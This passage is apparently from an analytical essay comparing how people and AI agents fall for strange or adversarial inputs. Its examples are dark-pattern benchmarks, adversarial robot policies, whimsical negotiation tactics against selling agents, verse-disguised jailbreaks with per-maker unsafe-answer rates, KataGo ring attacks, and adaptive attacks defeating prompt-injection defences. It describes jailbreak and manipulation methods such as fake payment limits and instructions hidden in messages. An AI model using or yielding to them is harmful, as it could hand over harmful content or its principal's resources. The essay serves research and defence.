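The argument also applies outside vision. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. Claudius dealt with customers through text messages, could not telephone a board member, and may have lost track of its instructions as the messages piled up. A human running the shop under those conditions would probably do worse than an ordinary shopkeeper.

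But fairness matters more for some purposes than for others. Firestone wants to know whether machines process information as people do, so a fair test for him would remove differences such as the agent's lack of a telephone. A shop owner who is choosing between the agent and a human manager is concerned with how much stock will be lost. If the agent would give stock away because it can't check a document, the owner has good reason to count the manager's telephone as an advantage.

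### What a fair trial would involve

One checklist for such comparisons, *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommends giving people and algorithms the same individual trials, and recruiting enough people who have never done the task. For the shop, this would mean hiring human shopkeepers who work only by text message, with the same stock, budget and instructions as the agent. The same customers would try the same tricks on both without knowing which was which, and the researchers would report every attempt, including those that failed. For the robot, a human would watch the feed from the robot's sensors while Marines approached, some of them walking normally.

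A fair trial would need to include both tricks that customers had developed by practising on chatbots and tricks borrowed from human swindlers. Using only the first kind would give the human shopkeepers an unfair advantage, and using only the second would favour the AI shopkeepers.

Studies of "dark patterns" come close to this design. These are web page features that trick visitors into doing something they did not want to do, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted such traps into 55 real shopping and service websites and gave the same kinds of errand to 29 people and five AI agents. The people avoided 67.5 per cent of the traps and the agents between 62.4 and 68.3 per cent, with no statistically detectable difference overall. Both did worst when the page hid important information.

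*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports a very different result from 600 artificial web tasks containing traps. People fell for the traps 31 per cent of the time, while six agents fell for them between 60 and 79 per cent of the time. The agents completed nearly every task on copies of the pages without traps, so the traps caused the failures.

| | Traps that caught people | Traps that caught agents |
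|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, all traps | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, fake popularity | 9.1% | 6.1–7.4% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, all artificial tasks | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, popularity claims | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |

The two studies found nearly the same results for people but different results for agents, even though both tested agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. How the researchers made the traps may explain part of the difference. Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each task and used the result to make the trap harder. They did this only once per task, to avoid tailoring the traps too closely to the agent, but they never used a human's attempt this way. Guo and colleagues tested a small group of people, so they could have missed a modest difference. The participants were also young and well educated and shopped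 online every week, so their score may be higher than the general public's.

People who expect a trick behave differently, so Guo and colleagues did not tell participants what the study was about, and 25 of the 29 believed that the traps belonged to the websites. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which also gave people and agents the same tasks, concealed its purpose for the same reason. But the traps in both studies are ordinary deceptions that companies developed to use on people. Equal scores on them would not show that people and agents are equally vulnerable to a claim that they are Soviet vending machines.

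### A thousand copies of one shopkeeper

Even if a model and an average person were equally easy to fool in a fair trial, the model could be the greater risk, because a company may run thousands of copies of it. Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops, and a given trick has a 1 per cent chance of working on either a human shopkeeper or the model. With 1,000 different people, about 10 shops would fall for it. With 1,000 identical copies that all respond alike, there is a 99 per cent chance that none would and a 1 per cent chance that all would.

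The average loss is 10 shops either way, but the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is about 3 shops with people and nearly 100 with copies. A thief who empties one automated shop can also expect the trick to work in the other 999, whereas fooling one person is weak evidence that the same trick will fool the next.

People, by contrast, remember being fooled and warn one another. Simons and Chabris had to discard the results of 14 viewers who had already heard of the effect. In an older experiment of the same type, people who noticed one unusual event were more likely to notice the next. But warnings do not always work. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, combined studies in which researchers warned people that someone was about to try to change their minds. Depending on their motives, people who are warned may resist more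 or may give way, for instance because they want to appear moderate.

The contrast between people and copies of a model is also less sharp than in the calculation. Two copies may respond differently because their instructions and earlier conversations differ, and because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. People are alike enough that the pennies trick worked on strangers in both America and Europe. The company can also correct all its copies at once, while a chain with 1,000 human shopkeepers would have to warn each of them and rely on them to remember.

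## Does the strangeness itself do the damage?

Trained systems may fail on strange inputs because the inputs are unlike their training data, or because a persistent opponent kept searching until something worked. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a strange input picked at random should do nearly as much damage as a carefully chosen one. If the search is the cause, most strange inputs should be harmless, and only the few that the search found should work. Anecdotes can't settle this because people retell only the strange inputs that worked, but an experiment can if it includes a suitable control, such as strange behaviour that nobody selected for its effect or an ordinary trick tried equally often.

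Researchers have run part of that comparison with simulated robots, with AI agents that haggle over coffee beans, and with dangerous requests rewritten as poems.

### An opponent that never stands up

The attack on KataGo grew out of earlier work with simulated humanoid robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker wins 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, but it wins 86 per cent of the time. The runner falls over without the adversary touching it.

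The runner was a competent player that other researchers had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's network fixed and let the adversary learn from how the runner moved, without access to the numbers inside that network. The adversary earned a reward only for winning, so it got no extra reward for lying down.

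In a penalty shoot-out, the adversary played the goalkeeper and again never stood up. It couldn't do this in sumo wrestling, where a fall loses the match, so it knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle it. The tactic worked less well against two other wrestlers. The adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of those matches, less than ordinary opponents did.

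### Flailing at random

An opponent lying on the ground is strange to a runner that trained against upright ones. To test whether strangeness alone was enough to win, Gleave and colleagues tried two untrained opponents, one that moved its joints at random and one that did not move them at all. Both won less than 1 per cent of the time in the running game and in sumo.

The sumo result is weak evidence, because a limp or flailing humanoid is likely to fall over and lose whatever the victim does. The running game is a much better control, because the successful adversary also spends the game on the ground. The two untrained opponents differ from it mainly in how they lie and move, and the runner got past both of them.

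In the penalty shoot-out, the untrained goalkeepers won between 30 and 50 per cent of the time. This alone doesn't show that strangeness does the damage, because a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses. Even a motionless one will win some games against a kicker that ignores it. To isolate the effect of strangeness, we need to compare the goalkeepers' win rate with how often the kicker misses an empty goal. If that is also 40 per cent of the time, the strange goalkeepers had no effect.

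Gleave and colleagues also measured how strange each opponent was to the victim's own network. When a neural network processes what its sensors report, each of its internal units takes a value, called an activation. The team recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 moments while a victim played a normal opponent. It then fitted a formula for how likely any combination of activations was:

$$p(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}w_k\,\mathcal{N}(a;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

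Here $a$ is the list of 128 activations. The formula describes their usual combinations as 20 overlapping clouds, each with a centre $\mu_k$, a shape $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$. A low $p(a)$ means the network is in a state it rarely enters against normal opponents.

The adversary produced the least likely activations, but the randomly moving opponent's were only slightly more likely, so the two were almost equally strange by this measure. Yet in the running game, the adversary won 86 per cent of the time, while the random opponent almost never won. In humanoid sumo, two ordinary wrestlers that had trained separately produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's.

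This is the best evidence in these studies that strangeness alone is not enough. It isn't conclusive, because the adversary was also the strangest opponent, and a network may tolerate strangeness up to some threshold and fail beyond it. The formula also treats all unusual activations alike, whereas a few of them may control the runner's balance. But if only a few activations matter, an adversary has to find the behaviour that disturbs them, which is the search view.

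### Hiding the opponent from the runner

Gleave and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the adversary won by getting in the runner's way. They blinded the runner by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a fixed value, typical of where an opponent starts. This handicapped the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent, but the blinded runner beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time.

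The adversary therefore did its damage through what the runner observed. An ideal reasoner never does worse for having more information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help. But the runner had learned to rely on its opponent's position, which helps against a blocker that plays normally, and the adversary exploited that reliance.

However, blinding removes both strangeness and search, so it doesn't separate their effects. The fixed position was ordinary, and the adversary had not chosen it. Only the untrained opponents separate the two, because they are strange but were not chosen for their effect.

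The adversaries did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. An ant's joint positions are described by 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim becomes more vulnerable as the adversary controls more numbers. This also fits the search view, because a larger space contains more harmful combinations. A simpler explanation is that four-legged bodies are harder to topple, and a comparison of two body types can't rule that out.

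If lying on the ground worked because it was unfamiliar, practice against it should have fixed the runner's weakness. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to around 10 per cent. A runner that practised only against the adversary lost its ability to play against normal opponents. A runner that practised against both did better, but a normal blocker beat it 57 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent before the extra training.

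The team then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. They also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, which might work on a person too. Retraining had made a prone opponent familiar and removed the confusion it caused, as the training-data view predicts, but the new adversaries could win without that confusion.

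### A person loitering at a corner

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022), a later study with a simpler robot, gives more support to the training-data view. Lim and Soh simulated a robot that had to carry two boxes to a cart while a person walked about on the other side of a road. Neither could cross the road, so the person could not obstruct the robot. The robot also received everyone's exact position, so it could not fail the way a camera system does when it misses what is there.

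The robot earned up to 6 points for moving the boxes and lost 0.005 points for every time step. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a person who took random steps, and all five scored close to the maximum. Then they trained simulated people to lower the robots' scores. These people learned to loiter in a small area near the edge of the map. In a typical failure, the robot delivered one box, set off for the second, then froze until time ran out. The worst drop in average score was 126 per cent, which is possible because a frozen robot keeps losing points and can fall below zero.

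Someone who takes each step in a random direction mostly stays near the same place, so the robots had seldom shared the map with a person in that corner. Lim and Soh therefore trained new robots with a person who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, which took the person across much more of the map. None of these robots averaged below 5.27 with any loitering person.

This tests coverage more cleanly than retraining the runner did, because the new robots had practised with a person who wandered widely rather than one trying to stop them. Wider experience was apparently enough, but oddly, the new robots had not learned to ignore the person completely, although the person was irrelevant to the task. Lim and Soh think the robots had learned to respond correctly wherever the person stood.

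Lim and Soh do not specify whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots or reused the old ones. This matters because Gleave and colleagues' first adversary also stopped working after its target was retrained, and only a new adversary revealed the remaining weakness. Lim and Soh's study also lacks a control equivalent to random flailing. Each adversary had 800,000 steps to find a harmful place to stand. Strangeness would be enough to explain the failures if a person standing in any rarely visited spot also froze the robots, but the search would matter more if only a few such spots did.

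Some adversaries harmed robots they had never trained against, occasionally more than those robots' own adversaries did. This suggests that the robots shared a weakness, which could come from training with the same dithering person or from a quirk of the learning algorithm they all used.

### Selling coffee beans at a loss

With language models, strange inputs have meaning, and an untrained control is harder to design. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, built a small market at Microsoft Research in which one AI agent sells coffee beans to another. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns in which to make offers, accept or walk away. If they trade $q$ beans at a price of $p$ dollars each, they end up with

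$$\text{seller}=40+q(p-4),\qquad \text{buyer}=30+q(8-p)$$

Both count their cash plus what their beans are worth to them. At any price between $4 and $8, both do better than by walking away. Below $4, the seller loses. The following sales assume the buyer buys as many whole beans as it can afford.

| Price per bean | Beans sold | Seller ends with | Buyer ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | $40 | $30 |
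| $6 | 5 | $50 | $40 |
| $5 | 6 | $46 | $48 |
| $3 | 10 | $30 | $80 |
| $2 | 10 | $20 | $90 |

In the sale at $3, the seller gives up all ten beans for $30. The beans were worth $40 to it, so it loses $10. The buyer spends all its money on beans worth $80 to it.

Huang and colleagues wanted tactics that human testers would not think of. They gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects as unrelated to coffee as Soviet history and ancient trade routes, and had it write about 12 negotiating strategies based on each, roughly 30,000 in all. In one strategy, based on an article about negotiation, the buyer treats the beans as hostages and asks the seller to name a ransom. In another, based on an article about neural networks, the buyer has a wallet that "mathematically cannot increase payment beyond $3 per bean".

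The buyer, which ran on GPT-5, used these strategies against three different sellers. Huang and colleagues report that the seller took a loss in 0.2 per cent of games when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5 per cent when it ran on GPT-5 and 17.1 per cent when it ran on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. When GPT-5 played itself 1,000 times without any strategy, neither side ever took a loss. ("GPT-5" here was the version GPT-5.1.)

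The difference for GPT-5 is unlikely to be chance. If it lost 0.5 per cent of games without strategies, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of playing 1,000 games without a loss. But the test games differed from the control games in more than strangeness. Each strategy also gave the buyer tactics and goals, while buyers in the control games had no such instructions. An ordinary instruction to offer $3 and never give up might have produced some losses too.

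The post gives no rate of loss for Qwen3-4B without strategies. A small model may lose track of what its beans are worth. It may also try to sell everything, which would cost it money even with an honest buyer, because a buyer with $30 can't pay $4 each for ten beans. Some of the 17.1 per cent may therefore be unrelated to hostages or wallets.

### The ordinary tactics that nobody counted

Huang and colleagues observed that the agents resisted the ordinary tactics of anchoring (opening with an extreme price), strategic concessions and appeals to authority. They infer that the models had learned in training how to answer these. They think the strange strategies worked because the models had no learned response to them and fell back on engaging with whatever the buyer said.

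However, the post gives no loss rate for the ordinary tactics and doesn't say how often the team tried them. These omissions matter because GPT-5 rarely lost even to the strange strategies, resisting them in 199 of 200 games. If the team had tried an ordinary tactic with the same success rate in 200 games, there would have been more than a one-in-three chance that it never worked. GPT-5's resistance to ordinary tactics is therefore compatible with equal loss rates for both kinds. A rate of one in 200 is also hard to reconcile with the post's statement that the strategies "consistently compromised" leading models.

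Strange and ordinary strategies are also hard to separate. One of the post's examples, a made-up "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price at $2, is an appeal to authority. A claim that a payment system has an upper limit is an ordinary lie, since many real systems have one. The hostage story is absurd, but it contains no false claim that would justify a low price. A loss rate for each kind of strategy would show whether the absurd ones did better than the plausible lies.

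Variety is another possible cause. The team measured how much the wording of different games overlapped. The score, which rises with repetition, was 0.85 for games without strategies and 0.47 for games with them. A buyer with 30,000 different ideas tries far more things than one that repeats three textbook tactics, so on the search view, we would expect some losses even if every idea were sensible.

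Microsoft Research published the team's promised follow-up, *SocialReasoning-Bench*, on 11 May 2026, five days after the first post. It tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on arranging meetings and buying products for a user. Some of the models' opponents follow carefully designed hostile strategies and others follow whimsical ones. The post reports the results for both kinds of opponent together, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison between them.

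The follow-up also scores agents differently, by their share of the value available in a deal, so an agent can score zero without accepting a deal worse than walking away. In the shopping test, all the models scored close to zero even against sellers with no hostile instructions, so a clever strategy could hardly lower their scores further. In the meetings test, hostile opponents considerably lowered the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the four models that often refused hostile requests in that test.

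A shorter Microsoft summary of the same work lists tactics that worked, including appeals to authority, claims that everyone else agrees, and warnings about losses. These are ordinary sales tactics. The first post had described models as resisting appeals to authority, but the two posts don't strictly contradict each other because their models and tasks differ. The summary shows that ordinary tactics can succeed against newer models than the ones in the coffee market.

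Other research on bargaining agents supports this. *Adversarial Resource Extraction Game*, or *AREG* (2026), had language models try to persuade each other to give up resources. Models that sought commitments step by step, a standard sales technique, tended to extract more, although this is a correlation. In an AI negotiation tournament that MIT Sloan describes, principles from human negotiation worked, but so did a trick specific to AI. One of the agents that claimed the most value put instructions in its messages to make its counterparts reveal private information.

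### Dangerous requests in verse

Unlike the coffee market, the poetry experiments have a control, which is the same request written in prose. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used a program to turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. They sent both versions to 25 models. On average, 8 per cent of the answers to the prose requests were unsafe, compared with 43 per cent for verse.

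| Maker of the models | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. All three judges were also among the models under test, which is a weakness but seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as DeepSeek's. The team also wrote 20 poems by hand, and these drew unsafe answers 62 per cent of the time. The 1,200 pairs are better evidence because nobody picked them for their effect.

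Differences between makers are evidence against the idea that strange wording does damage by itself. Every model received the same poems, but DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers about 14 times as often as Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 even gave unsafe answers less often to verse (0.6 per cent) than to prose (2.3 per cent). Differences in the makers' safety training are the most likely reason, although the study did not test this.

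Bisconti and colleagues also compare verse with more ordinary disguises. MLCommons, the industry group behind the benchmark, had rewritten the same kinds of request using known tricks, and in its tests the share of unsafe answers rose from 20 to 40 per cent. Verse produced a larger rise but ended at nearly the same level. MLCommons used a different grading system, which may explain why its starting rate was much higher. The comparison therefore can't show whether poems work better than the usual tricks, but it does make it unlikely that they are far more effective.

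### What models can read and what they refuse

The usual explanation for these results is that a model can understand more kinds of text than its safety training covers. Bisconti and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization", a term from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. A model learns to read poetry, archaic prose and foreign languages, but it learns to refuse harmful requests from a much smaller set of examples, most of them plainly worded. It can therefore understand a harmful request written in verse but may fail to refuse it.

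This explanation also attributes the failure to missing training data. But while DARPA's robot presumably had no useful knowledge of somersaulting people, a model that gives a useful answer to a dangerous request written as a poem must understand the poem. The input must therefore resemble what the model saw in one part of its training but not in another.

Let $c$ be the chance that a model works out what a request is asking for, and $r$ the chance that it refuses once it has. The chance of an unsafe answer is then

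$$c\,(1-r)$$

In an invented example, a plain request has a $c$ of 1 and an $r$ of 0.95, so 5 per cent of answers are unsafe. An unusual but readable request has a $c$ of 0.9 and an $r$ of 0.4, which gives 54 per cent. If the wording is so strange that the model can rarely decipher it, $c$ might be 0.1, and with $r$ still at 0.4 the rate falls to 6 per cent. On this account, strangeness does damage only up to a point. Complete gibberish is harmless, as random flailing was to the runner, though for a different reason.

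The formula could also explain why smaller models were often safer. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 6.1 per cent of the poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.7 per cent and GPT-5 nano to 1.5 per cent. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors, or may refuse whenever an input looks odd.

But their statement that smaller models "consistently" refuse more often is too strong. Of OpenAI's two open-weight models, the smaller gave unsafe answers to 23 per cent of the poems and the larger to 9 per cent. The smaller Qwen model also did worse than the larger one, at 69 per cent against 55, and Google's three models had nearly equal rates. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) later tested a different literary disguise on 26 models and found no substantial effect of size. Researchers could test the decoding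 idea directly by checking how well small models paraphrase harmless poems in the same style.

A poem rhymes, has a rhythm, is longer than a plain request, and usually says things indirectly. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tested which of these features matter in one model, Qwen3-14B. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and changed one feature at a time. On average, a single change switched the outcome between safe and unsafe in about 16 per cent of cases. Removing the rhyme, for instance, turned 5 of 30 unsafe answers into refusals.

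No single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. The team concludes that poems work because irregularities accumulate and the explicit vocabulary that safety training teaches models to recognize is absent. With only 30 pairs per test, a device with a modest effect would be hard to distinguish from one with none. If the conclusion is right, the original comparison did not isolate strangeness, because the verse was both odder and less explicit than the prose. An indirect request in ordinary prose might have done some of the same damage.

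The verse form registered clearly in the model but did not make it refuse, so the failure did not come from mistaking verse for prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, which show how strongly it draws on each earlier word as it writes the next. From these patterns, a simple classifier could tell whether a request was in verse with 98.5 per cent accuracy. It predicted whether the answer would be unsafe with only about 66 per cent accuracy, and did no better on prose than on verse. The study looked only at attention, so other parts of the network may contain a stronger signal about safety.

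The newest figures come from a wider test. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote harmful requests in five styles borrowed from literature and scholarship and sent them to 31 models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3.8 per cent for the original requests to about 55 per cent for the rewritten ones. Anthropic's models again did best, at 17 per cent. The figure was 42 per cent for OpenAI's models and more than 65 per cent for those of several other makers.

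These rates are mostly higher than those for verse, but they do not show that models have become less safe, because the disguises changed as well. The weakest of the five styles drew unsafe answers 37 per cent of the time and the strongest 65 per cent. Galisai and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar each style was to the models, so we cannot tell whether the stranger styles did more damage. The rewriting also changed the model's task, so this was a less pure test of style than the verse.

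### An experiment that would separate the causes

The coffee market is the best place to settle the question, because losses there can be calculated instead of left to a judge's opinion, and the experiment requires no dangerous material. Most of the tools already exist. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another test of negotiating agents, a program decides the opponent's offers and a language model only puts them into words. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) compares such tests on features that include fixed economics and paired tactics. According to Microsoft's *Generating data*, the manual for the follow-up benchmark, researchers can run hand-written and whimsical attacks on the same tasks.

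In a matched experiment, every buyer would make the same offers in the same order and send the same number of messages of similar length. Only the wording would differ. For example, one buyer could blame a $3 payment limit on a bank's rules, and another could blame it on a wallet with a mathematical ailment. People who did not know the study's purpose would rate how silly and how believable each message was, and these two ratings would divide the messages into four groups.

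| | Ordinary wording | Absurd wording |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | A | B |
| Picked because it worked in earlier games | C | D |

All four groups would play new games, so that messages which had merely been lucky would lose their advantage. Let $L_A$ be the share of games in which sellers lose money to group A, and so on. If strangeness does damage by itself, $L_B$ will be higher than $L_A$, even though nobody selected either group for its effect. If searching does the damage, $L_C$ will exceed $L_A$ and $L_D$ will exceed $L_B$. Absurd wording might also be harmless on average but contain more exploitable tricks for a search to find. In that case $L_A$ and $L_B$ would be about equal, and this difference would be positive:

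$$(L_D-L_C)-(L_B-L_A)$$

The robot experiments make this last outcome plausible, because random flailing almost never beat the runner, while a search through the same kinds of movement found one that usually beat it. But random movements have no meaning, whereas even a randomly chosen story about hostages contains a premise that a language model can act on.

The experiment would be affordable. To have a good chance of distinguishing a loss rate of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, each group would need about 3,000 games. A few hundred might be enough with a model as easy to exploit as Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues have already run thousands of games with something close to group B, so they could learn a good deal just by adding group A, in which equally insistent buyers talk like ordinary coffee traders.

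## Do repairs and stronger models end the problem?

A repair may stop only the trick that prompted it, or it may also stop the next one. Most public accounts of these failures end before anyone has looked for another trick. KataGo's history is much more complete because researchers attacked the program again after each repair.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a 2024 study by several members of the team that first beat KataGo, examines three defences. Go should be an easy setting for a defence because KataGo plays at a superhuman level, its opponent can only place a stone or pass, and Go players can easily teach a novice to resist the ring trick. The researchers tested each defence by training a new adversary against the defended program, giving it the same access to the program's network as in the original attack.

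### Practising with rings

The first defence was the ring practice that David Wu had already added to KataGo's training. It grew to a few tenths of a per cent of the practice games as online players found other kinds of ring. The team attacked the December 2023 network, which had received more than twice as much ring practice as the version that lost 47 per cent of its games in the first round of retraining.

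A new ring adversary won 65 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Its win rate fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary for general readers. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. The team then trained another adversary, which built larger, more oblong rings and won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Training on such positions did help, since the original adversary had won 72 per cent of its games against an unrepaired KataGo that used far more search. But KataGo still lost more than half its games to a player with a beginner's skills, which is a serious weakness.

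The team also found a trick that involves no ring. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo makes a pointless move, which lets the adversary capture two of KataGo's stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. A group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead therefore survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. A likely explanation is that similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters, so training did little to teach the network to account for it.

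This "gift" adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which that network becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took 6 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. It did worse when KataGo searched more.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method only adds positions that somebody has already found. For the second defence, the team tried to find new attacks and repair the weaknesses they exposed. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would stay good at normal Go.

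Each new KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, and it usually beat all the earlier ones too. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computing power used for the last KataGo, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary that had never trained against the intermediate versions won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the nine rounds had made KataGo considerably harder to beat when it searched further.

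All these adversaries captured rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person could defend against one about as easily as another. KataGo apparently learned each variation separately. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The team thinks a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but someone would first have to find a way to produce them with less computing power.

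### A different kind of network

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule that fails on large groups. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, can relate distant points directly, so the team trained one to play Go from scratch to test whether this was the cause. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans when given 32,768 visits per move.

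An adversary adapted from the original one beat the transformer in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Even without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, though it plays so badly that it should never beat a strong opponent. These results make convolution an unlikely cause, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. The team now suspects self-play, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that neither copy would choose.

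| Defence | New adversary's trick | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring practice, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring practice, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring practice, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
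| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence in the table lost often to at least one new adversary. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and KataGo had different amounts of search.

### KataGo in 2026

In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". A group of stones is normally safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by its corners, but this rule fails when the group loops back on itself. People also find this confusing at first, but they usually learn it after a few examples. Wu thinks the network needs examples of nearly every combination of eyes, surrounding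 groups and ring sizes, and there are too many combinations to add by hand.

According to KataGo's website, the program has officially supported transformers since July 2026, its practice games started switching to them in late August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. The website's announcements cover strength and speed, not rings. The 2024 experiment is a reason to expect that the new networks still misjudge some rings, but the transformer in that experiment was weaker and had much less training, so someone would have to attack the new ones to find out.

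Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one on 21 July 2026, winning the last by 11.5 points, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently won by playing well, so the match has little to do with absurd inputs.

The second story does concern them. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a live stream that a person can beat the best Go programs by playing dumb, even after giving the program nine extra stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke described wearing the program down with messy moves that it follows. This sounds like the ring trick, which Kellin Pelrine used to win with the same handicap in the original study. But the report includes no game records, and Ke did not name a version of KataGo, so his claim adds little to what was already known.

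### Twelve defences for chatbots

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs or adjusts it after seeing the defence. The new Go adversaries were adaptive, while the old ring adversary, which retraining had defeated, was not. Researchers have often tested published chatbot defences only against a fixed list of old, non-adaptive attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the chatbot reads for its user, such as an email. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

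| Type of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew how it worked |

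MetaSecAlign's results depended heavily on the type of test. A fixed set of attacks succeeded only 2 per cent of the time. The model had learned to resist known attacks by training against them, much as KataGo had learned to resist particular rings.

The figures are for determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, and some of their attacks received detailed feedback, such as a filter's confidence score. A customer trying jokes on a shop's chatbot has neither advantage, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also used different tests for different defences, so PIGuard's 71 per cent doesn't prove that it is the best of the 12.

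They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. One success by anyone was enough, and with so many people trying, even a trick that rarely works will probably work for someone. The contest therefore doesn't show that a typical person is better at this than a program, but it does show what a company should expect when it opens a chatbot to the public, since the public also attacks collectively. The newsroom's Claudius likewise gave in only after more people could message it.

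Attacks also have to fit the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with six defences for trained agents and 432 versions of one type of attacker, each with different training settings. For each defence, the researchers picked the most damaging 5 per cent of attackers, or about 22. They compared these lists using the Jaccard similarity, which for two lists $A$ and $B$ is

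$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

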